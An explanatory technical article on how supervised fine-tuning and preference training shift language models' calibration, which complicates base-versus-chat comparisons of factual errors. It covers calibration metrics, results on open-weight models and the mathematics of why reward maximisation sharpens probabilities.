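# How calibration shifts from preference training confound comparisons between base and chat models

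## What does comparing a base model with its chat model test, and what does calibration mean?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Most such models exist in two versions. The base model comes from pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The chat model is the same network after post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. To find out where a chat model's behaviour comes from, researchers often ask both versions the same question and compare the results. For factual errors, this comparison is harder to interpret because post-training usually makes a model's probabilities more extreme than its accuracy warrants. The two versions can therefore differ in how confidently they answer as well as in what they know.

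*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a chat model stating falsehoods. In May 2025, the researchers asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

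Pretraining alone could produce such an error. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so the model needs to have seen the date, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could also be responsible. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model for high scores end up rewarding guesses. The error alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3 never learned the date or whether post-training taught it to answer where the base model would have shown some doubt.

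### How a base model becomes a chat model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the network learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. Human labelers wrote the first answers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. During SFT, the network still predicts the next token, but now in dialogues.

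Preference training uses judgements of which answer is better, so it doesn't require an ideal answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

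The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics or code. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm rates each answer relative to the others. Preference training can use the same algorithm, so the two stages are distinguished by the source of the reward. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, runs GRPO against a learned reward model for open-ended requests, which no program can check.

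The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the model from each stage, so anyone can put the same question to every checkpoint. This comparison is often impossible because the base model isn't public, as with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of similar strength. The Olmo team also added instruction data and worked reasoning late in base training to prepare the model for post-training. A current base model has therefore not always been trained only to predict found text, and it may already show some behavior that looks like an effect of post-training.

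### The inference and its hidden assumption

If a base model gives the true answer and its chat model gives a false one, researchers who compare them infer that post-training introduced the error. If both give the false answer, they infer that the base model lacked the knowledge and post-training preserved the error.

This relies on the view that a model learns its facts in pretraining, while post-training mostly teaches format and style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) traces the view to Zhou and colleagues, who called it the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. Du, Li and colleagues offer some support for it in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They copied internal states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recorded which copies pushed the model's verdict towards "true". The places where copying had this effect were nearly the same in the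 base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. States from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but states from the chat model often failed in the base model, so post-training had also added something new.

Even if that premise holds, the two verdicts are less precise than they sound. An error that both models make can have causes other than ignorance. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced false statements back to pretraining text and separates three cases: the text contained the right fact, it contained a wrong fact or a fact out of context, or it contained neither. The model is ignorant in the ordinary sense only in the third case.

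A base model can also answer a question wrongly despite having learned the answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sort answers from before and after a round of training into right, wrong and "I don't know". When a wrong answer becomes right, they acknowledge that training may only have helped the model use a fact it already had. They don't count a change from right to wrong as dishonesty, because training can damage an ability (catastrophic forgetting). They also acknowledge using the accuracy of answers as a proxy for knowledge because they have no direct way to inspect it.

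A bigger worry is that the comparison assumes the two models' outputs express belief on the same scale. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, describe the assumption for a single model. Let $c(x, y)$ be the model's credence that $y$ is the right answer to question $x$, and $g(x, y)$ be how often it produces $y$ when asked $x$. Credence is uncertainty about the world, whereas $g$ describes random draws from a program, so the two need not be equal. Matta and colleagues call the claim that $g = c$ "sampling faithfulness" and note that researchers usually assume it without saying so. The base-chat comparison requires it to hold for both models, or at least requires the relation between $g$ and $c$ to be the same in both. If post-training changes $g$ but not $c$, the models will answer differently even though they have the same knowledge.

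The same probability may not mean the same thing in a base model and a chat model. The RLHF Book, a textbook and course on post-training, relays a view of the base model as a simulator of many characters, from which post-training selects one default assistant. If this is roughly right, a base model's 55% for an answer is partly a prediction of what a range of writers, both reliable and unreliable, would write.

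The prompts differ too, because chat models expect a template with special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B responded to prompts in that format with gibberish. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a base model to test whether post-training installs the habit of going along with a user's opinion. The study rewords its prompts for the base model and also runs the chat model on the new wording, so wording cannot explain the difference between the models, though the template still can.

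### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Collect all the answers that a model held at 70%: if the model is calibrated, about 70% of them are right. With $\hat{c}$ for the measured confidence and $z$ for correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid \hat{c} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Matta and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. If we keep only the questions that a perfectly calibrated model got wrong, every remaining answer is overconfident. Anyone who starts from a chat model's falsehoods has made the same selection, and should expect the model's confidence to look too high even if post-training did not change it.

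The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared error over individual answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{c}_i - z_i)^2.$$

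Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and gets four of the first five and two of the second five right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in the upper bin and 0.2 in the lower bin. Each bin has half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared error. At 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one; at 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared errors add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

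A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The diagonal represents perfect calibration, and bars that stop below it indicate overconfidence, as in the plots in *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In the example, one bar reaches 0.8 where the diagonal is at 0.9, and the other reaches 0.4 where the diagonal is at 0.6, so both show overconfidence.

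ECE values from different papers are hard to compare because papers differ in how many bins they use and what they put in them. Tan and colleagues use ten bins, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen. This choice can affect the ECE because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out in a wide bin. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) score the model's confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question, including the three wrong ones, while Tan and colleagues score only the answer that the model gave.

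### Discrimination

Now suppose the model had assigned a confidence of 0.6 to all ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so ECE is zero, but the confidence doesn't show which six. Both Matta and colleagues and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) use this constant predictor to show that calibration is not enough. The predictor lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level.

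The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes AUROC more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The ten answers form 24 pairs of a right and a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

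The table keeps the ten answers and their correctness fixed and changes only the confidence.

| Confidence in the two groups of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Raising the confidence more than doubles ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ordering, which is why the miscalibrated model in the top row still beats the constant one. It is also a strictly proper scoring rule. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p - q)$, so only $p = q$ minimises the expected score.

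If post-training only makes the chat model more confident than its base model, as between the top two rows, its confidence scores still rank doubtful answers lower, and someone could rescale them. If AUROC falls, the scores have lost information about which answers are wrong. Laubrock makes a similar distinction using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that separates a judge's sensitivity (how well the judge tells signal from noise) from the criterion (how readily the judge says yes). A change in criterion can alter many answers even if the evidence behind them stays the same.

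### Ways of reading confidence

All of these measures presuppose a number for confidence, and researchers get it in several ways that are easy to mix up.

Token-level confidence comes straight from the output distribution. For a multiple-choice question it is the probability of the letter. For a free-form answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, Tan and colleagues take the average

$$\hat{c}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

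where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The weakness is wording. As Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out, a model can name the capital of France in one word or in a full sentence, and it is unclear how to turn the token probabilities of such different strings into confidence in the one answer they share.

Sampled confidence avoids this by repeating the question. Nakkiran and colleagues ask a model the same question many times, use another model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven replies in ten amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The result depends on the sampling settings. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas Matta and colleagues draw 16 replies at temperature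 0.5, which favours the more likely tokens, and discard replies that decline to answer. In the birthday example, three tries gave three different dates, so the sampled confidence is a third, even though each reply was just a date with no sign of doubt.

P(True) is a confidence measure in which the prompt shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The confidence is $P(\text{True}) / (P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}))$, computed from the probabilities of those two tokens. Matta and colleagues call this "logit-based" confidence, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also use that label for the probability of the answer token itself, so "logit-based" figures from different papers may not be comparable.

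Verbalized confidence is the answer a model writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for a percentage in one condition. In another, they ask for one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and map the phrases to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

Sampled confidence counts as a measure of belief only if sampling faithfulness holds. Token-level confidence needs much the same assumption, since it comes from the same distribution without the sampling. P(True) and verbalized confidence don't need this assumption, but Matta and colleagues note that both methods require the model to introspect accurately and express the result in a calibrated way. If a chat model gives the same date in nine samples out of ten but, when asked, puts its confidence in that date at 60%, we can't assume that either figure is what the model believes.

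## How much does post-training change calibration, and which stage does it?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. They mainly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In a quick side experiment, they also tested a chat model they had trained from these base models with RLHF. Its confidence was far from its accuracy on three evaluations, but adjusting its temperature removed most of the error.

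Temperature controls how spread out a model's probabilities are. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With $T = 1$, these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher $T$ brings them closer together but keeps them in the same order, so the model's most probable answer doesn't change. Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$ for all three evaluations.

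To see how large a correction this is, suppose a base model gives 55% to one option and 15% to each of the other three. If post-training multiplied every score by 2.5, the chat model would give the first option about 90%. Setting $T = 2.5$ would undo this and return the figure to 55%. This kind of change, called sharpening, moves probability towards the answers that were already most likely and keeps their order.

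Kadavath and colleagues weren't surprised by the result, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever gets the most reward. They also mention a similar pattern in earlier tests of gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. But they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

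The GPT-4 technical report (OpenAI, 2023) makes a similar comparison, with two calibration plots for a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The base version of GPT-4 followed the diagonal almost exactly, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. The plots don't separate the stages of post-training, so they don't show whether RLHF or the supervised fine-tuning before it caused the change.

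### Six open-weight models on MMLU

The most direct recent evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who tested the base and chat versions of six open-weight models in June 2026. They wanted to know how much of the miscalibration comes from the chat template, since earlier studies had tested chat models only in that format. The format could plausibly distort the probabilities of the first few tokens, because chat models often begin a reply with a word like "Certainly".

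They ran each model on MMLU in three conditions. In the first, the base model saw a plain prompt with the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The chat model saw the same plain prompt in the second condition and the question inside its chat template in the third. In each condition, they read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly from the model's output.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat without template | ECE, chat with template |
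|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six chat models are more accurate but worse calibrated than their base models. On average, post-training raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131 when the prompt stays the same. Using the chat template adds another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. The average ECE rises from about 0.06 for a base model to 0.22 for a chat model in normal use.

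Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause and that the template makes it worse. This is right on average, but the split varies a lot between families. In Qwen3 4B, almost all of the increase appears without the template. In the two Llama models, the template accounts for about half. Comparing Llama's base model under a plain prompt with its chat model under a template therefore combines two effects of similar size. Running the chat model on the plain prompt as well would separate them.

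Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. With its template, it answers 58.1% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of 1 − 0.581 = 0.419. Gemma's is 0.421, so it is about as overconfident as a model with its accuracy can be. If it gives a false answer to one of these questions with near-total confidence, we learn almost nothing about that answer from the confidence, because the model is nearly as confident when it is right.

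This calculation assumes that the ECE covers only the answer the model chose, which is probably right even though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options. Over all four options, a fully certain model with 58.1% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.21, half of what they report. Their Brier score for Gemma, 0.416, is also too high for four-option scoring at that accuracy. Scoring only the chosen answer would also make the figures easier to compare with those in other papers.

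One such paper, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures confidence as the probability of the chosen option on MMLU. It reports an ECE of 0.238 for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, close to the 0.245 in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reports 0.108, which is closer to the table's value without the template (0.118) than to its value with the template (0.167).

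Smaller models seem to lose more calibration than larger ones. Within each family in the table, ECE increases roughly twice as much for the small model as for the large one. Luo and colleagues also found a higher ECE in the 7B Qwen2.5 chat model (0.207) than in the 32B one (0.113). Three families with two sizes each are weak evidence of a trend, but it would be risky to assume that a shift measured on a 4B model is the same for a 70B model.

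The Brier score also got worse in all six models, from 0.171 to 0.201 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.197 to 0.416 in Gemma 3 4B. The score improves with accuracy, so the extra overconfidence outweighed the gain in right answers. The worse scores don't show whether discrimination also fell.

### Does a temperature adjustment still work?

Kadavath and colleagues warned about more intensive training, and newer models usually go through much more post-training than their 2022 chat model did. Luo and colleagues provide a partial test of that warning on newer models. As a reference for their own method, they fit a single temperature to each chat model using questions with known answers. This reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.015 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.238 to 0.052 in Gemma 3 27B.

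Fitting a single temperature per model still removes most of the calibration error, at least on MMLU. The correction is less complete for Gemma, which still has an ECE of 0.05. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the same temperature worked on three evaluations. The MMLU result is weaker in that respect, because a temperature fitted on MMLU may not work on other questions.

A temperature can't account for everything post-training does, though, because it never changes the preferred answer and so can't change accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.8% on the same plain prompt, so post-training must have changed some of its answers as well as its confidence.

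Luo and colleagues measured how far the base and chat versions of this model differed at each layer. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's internal state into probabilities for the four options, as if the network had stopped there. When both versions chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions stayed similar throughout, but the chat version's final confidence was higher. When they chose different answers, their predictions were similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

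The first group is more misleading for someone tracing the origin of a false answer. Both versions of the model prefer the same wrong option and seem to reach it in much the same way, but the chat model gives it a much higher probability. Someone who sees only the outputs could think that post-training created a false belief.

### Open-ended questions

Multiple-choice questions can be answered with a single letter, but most real questions can't. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears when a model has to produce the answer itself. In November 2025, they reported more than 650 experiments on base and chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

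The researchers used four sets of questions. TriviaQA contains trivia, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for OpenAI's models. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly contains competition-level mathematics. Every prompt included five worked examples. They asked for the answer in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning that ends in an answer (chain of thought).

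Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question. They took the most common answer as the model's prediction and the share of replies that gave it as the model's confidence. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE, which doesn't depend on where the bin edges fall.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. This is a stronger result than good calibration on multiple-choice letters, because the model has a huge number of possible answers and can word each in many ways. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. They got fewer answers right, and their replies agreed with each other correspondingly less often.

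Many chat models were miscalibrated on the same questions, usually through overconfidence. When a chat model gives the same answer in 45 of 50 replies, that answer is typically right less than 90% of the time. Asking a chat model the same question repeatedly is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is guessing. A base model that is unsure tends to give a mix of answers, but the chat model may give one of them nearly every time.

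These results and those on MMLU support each other because the two methods have different weaknesses. The probability of a letter could reflect how a model handles the letters A to D. Sampled confidence avoids this problem but depends on another model to judge which replies mean the same thing. The two problems are unlikely to produce the same difference between base and chat models.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

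Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't show which stage of post-training made calibration worse. Researchers have to measure calibration after each stage, and the two studies that did this seem to disagree.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, blamed worse calibration on supervised fine-tuning, which they call instruction tuning. They measured token-level confidence on three tasks: predicting a token from ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early base model from Meta, on equal-sized samples from one of two sets of example answers. Alpaca is a synthetic set that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant is a set of conversations written by thousands of volunteers.

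Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm, and after one pass through the data the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, though further passes made calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its answers cluster around fewer kinds of content than OpenAssistant's. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate variety from the other differences between the datasets.

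They then took the model that had completed three passes through Alpaca and trained it further with RLHF, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To their surprise, calibration got no worse, even after three passes of RLHF.

Nakkiran and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared the base model Mistral 7B with two versions of Zephyr, a chat model built on it. One version had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and the other had then gone through DPO. The supervised model's calibration was about as acceptable as the base model's, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. Preference training seems to have caused most of the miscalibration in this case.

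At least four differences between the studies could explain this.

RLHF and DPO started from different models. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to the model whose calibration supervised fine-tuning had harmed the most. That model was already overconfident, so it had less calibration left to lose. DPO started from a Zephyr model that was still fairly well calibrated. So preference training could still harm a calibrated model, even though RLHF did no further harm to an overconfident one.

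Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Their supervised fine-tuning results show that LoRA protects calibration. With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next, while ordinary fine-tuning made it visibly worse. They therefore compared RLHF using a method that limits calibration damage with supervised fine-tuning that didn't use it. For the Zephyr models, both stages trained all the weights.

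Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which penalises a model for putting too much probability on the wrong token. Preference training has no such penalty, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected it to disturb calibration. The fine-tuning penalty applies only to the training examples, though. A model that goes through a small set several times can become overconfident on them, and this may carry over to new questions. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on unseen data has started to rise. Overconfidence from repetition would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw calibration improve after one pass through OpenAssistant and then deteriorate.

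The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different measures. Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of single tokens, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often whole answers agreed in meaning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to phrase its replies in a certain way, which could make individual tokens more predictable without making the model more committed to one answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because MMLU is multiple choice and a single token gives the whole answer.

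Synthetic data probably doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Zephyr's supervised training also relied on dialogues that another language model generated, and it kept its calibration.

The evidence suggests that either stage can cause overconfidence, depending on how developers run it. The Mistral lineage is good evidence that preference training can harm calibration in a model that was still well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but it is only one lineage and it tests DPO rather than RLHF. Zhu and colleagues provide good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Their RLHF experiment doesn't show that RLHF is harmless, because the training was too gentle and the starting model was already too poorly calibrated.

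We know even less about reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, because neither study isolates its effect. Luo and colleagues applied their correction to versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO, and it reduced calibration error in all three. Each version therefore had some miscalibration to correct, but the result doesn't show how much was there before the PPO, DPO or GRPO training.

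The Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a better test, because a researcher could give the model from every stage the same questions in the same plain prompt and measure both token-level and sampled confidence. Until someone does this for several model families, it's safer to attribute a chat model's overconfidence to post-training as a whole than to RLHF in particular.

### When models are underconfident

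Models are often overconfident after post-training, but not always, and base models aren't always well calibrated. The clearest exceptions in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments involve step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

Base models were underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step but well calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause of the underconfidence. Chat models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

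The underconfidence comes from how this measure works. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times and gets the right answer 30 times, while different mistakes lead to different wrong answers in the other 20 attempts. The right answer wins the vote with a confidence of 60%. If this happens on most problems, the winning answer is almost always right, even though its confidence is only about 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K.

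Whether such a model is underconfident depends on what the 60% refers to. That figure is much too low as an estimate of whether the most common answer is right, but accurate as an estimate of whether a single reply is right, because 60% of the replies are. A user normally sees only one reply. When comparing base and chat models, it's therefore important to decide in advance whether confidence describes the most common answer or a single reply.

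The response style also needs to match. Someone who lets the base model reason step by step but asks the chat model for an immediate answer could find one underconfident and the other overconfident, and wrongly attribute the whole gap to post-training. This mistake is easy to make with chat models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models, especially from the Qwen family, reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for a single word, and had to exclude those replies on the mathematics problems.

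The format of the question can also worsen a base model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when the model could see all the options and answer with a letter. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell substantially. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing that option, and showing it more examples didn't help.

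Base models may also be poorly calibrated on common misconceptions, which matters for a study of falsehoods. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as questions about popular myths. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on it when they could see the answer options. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test it, but they point out that their explanation gives no reason to expect good calibration there when models answer freely. If many writers repeat a myth, a base model can learn to repeat it with high confidence, so the base model's probability isn't a reliable standard for every kind of question.

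### Closed models

The detailed evidence since the GPT-4 report comes from open-weight models, because the comparison needs a public base model. None of the models tested is among the strongest of 2026. The size of the shift in the strongest models is unknown, and it may differ from the 0.16 average increase that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports the raw confidence of several commercial chat models. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Many of those answers may have been right, so these figures don't prove that the models were overconfident. Without figures for the base models, we also can't tell how much of this certainty came from post-training.

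But they do show a practical limit on correcting a model's confidence from the outside. A temperature rescales the differences between an answer's score and those of the other answers. If the reported probability of one answer is 1.0, none is left for the others, and no temperature can restore it. This happens for almost half of GPT-4o mini's answers on MMLU, so their reported probabilities don't distinguish likely right answers from likely wrong ones.

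## Why does preference training make a model's answers more extreme?

In pretraining, a model's loss falls when its confidence moves closer to its accuracy. Preference training maximises a reward that may have little to do with accuracy, which is the basic reason calibration can get worse. The reward can change a model's answers in two ways, and only one of them always keeps the base model's preferred answer.

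### Why a base model is calibrated

The pretraining loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% right. If we count only whether its answer was right, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to about 0.673, even if the model learned no new facts.

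Nakkiran and colleagues use the same example to introduce their theory of why base models are calibrated. A language model produces strings of tokens, so they group all the strings that express the same answer. They then consider simple adjustments to $c$, the model's confidence in its most likely answer. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every string that expresses that answer by the same factor, $e^{\tau(c)}$, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, a factor of about 0.64 would lower the model's confidence from 70% to 60%.

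A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its average loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has this property exactly when its confidence in its most likely answer is perfectly calibrated. They also prove that a model is close to locally loss-optimal exactly when it is close to calibrated.

The theorem doesn't show that pretraining produces such a model, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement the network could easily learn. They have only partial proofs for this step, but the assumption is fairly weak because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one.

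How easy an adjustment is to learn depends on the task. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. It can do this only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with "Paris", though it doesn't need to know whether "Paris" is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated. This helps explain why base models lose calibration when they reason step by step, since a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

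The theory doesn't cover preference training, which uses a different kind of loss. Preference training tends to worsen calibration because of what it optimises.

### What preference training optimises

RLHF looks for a model with a high average reward that hasn't moved too far from a reference model. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $r(x,y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The objective for one question is

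$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

We can find the best model by writing down a candidate:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

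where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) explains that algorithms such as PPO and GRPO approximate the gradients of this objective, while DPO fits the model directly to the formula for the optimum.

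The reference is often not the base model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The formula then describes only the change from preference training, while a comparison with the base model also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 55% and the only other answer 45%. If the first answer's reward is higher than the other's by $\beta$, its probability rises to 77%, and if it is higher by $3\beta$, to 96%. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so both figures are the same whether answers of this kind are right half the time or always.

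Rewarding a model for correct answers still makes its answers too extreme. Suppose the model can't tell a set of questions apart, and answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on the rest. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives A with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, which keeps rising until $p = 1$, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at $p = 0.6$. A KL penalty keeps the optimum below 1 but still above 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives A with probability 0.6, the optimum is $p \approx 0.92$.

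*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues in general terms that maximising expected reward pushes a model to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. How overconfident the model becomes therefore depends on the penalty's weight, $\beta$, which developers don't normally choose with calibration in mind.

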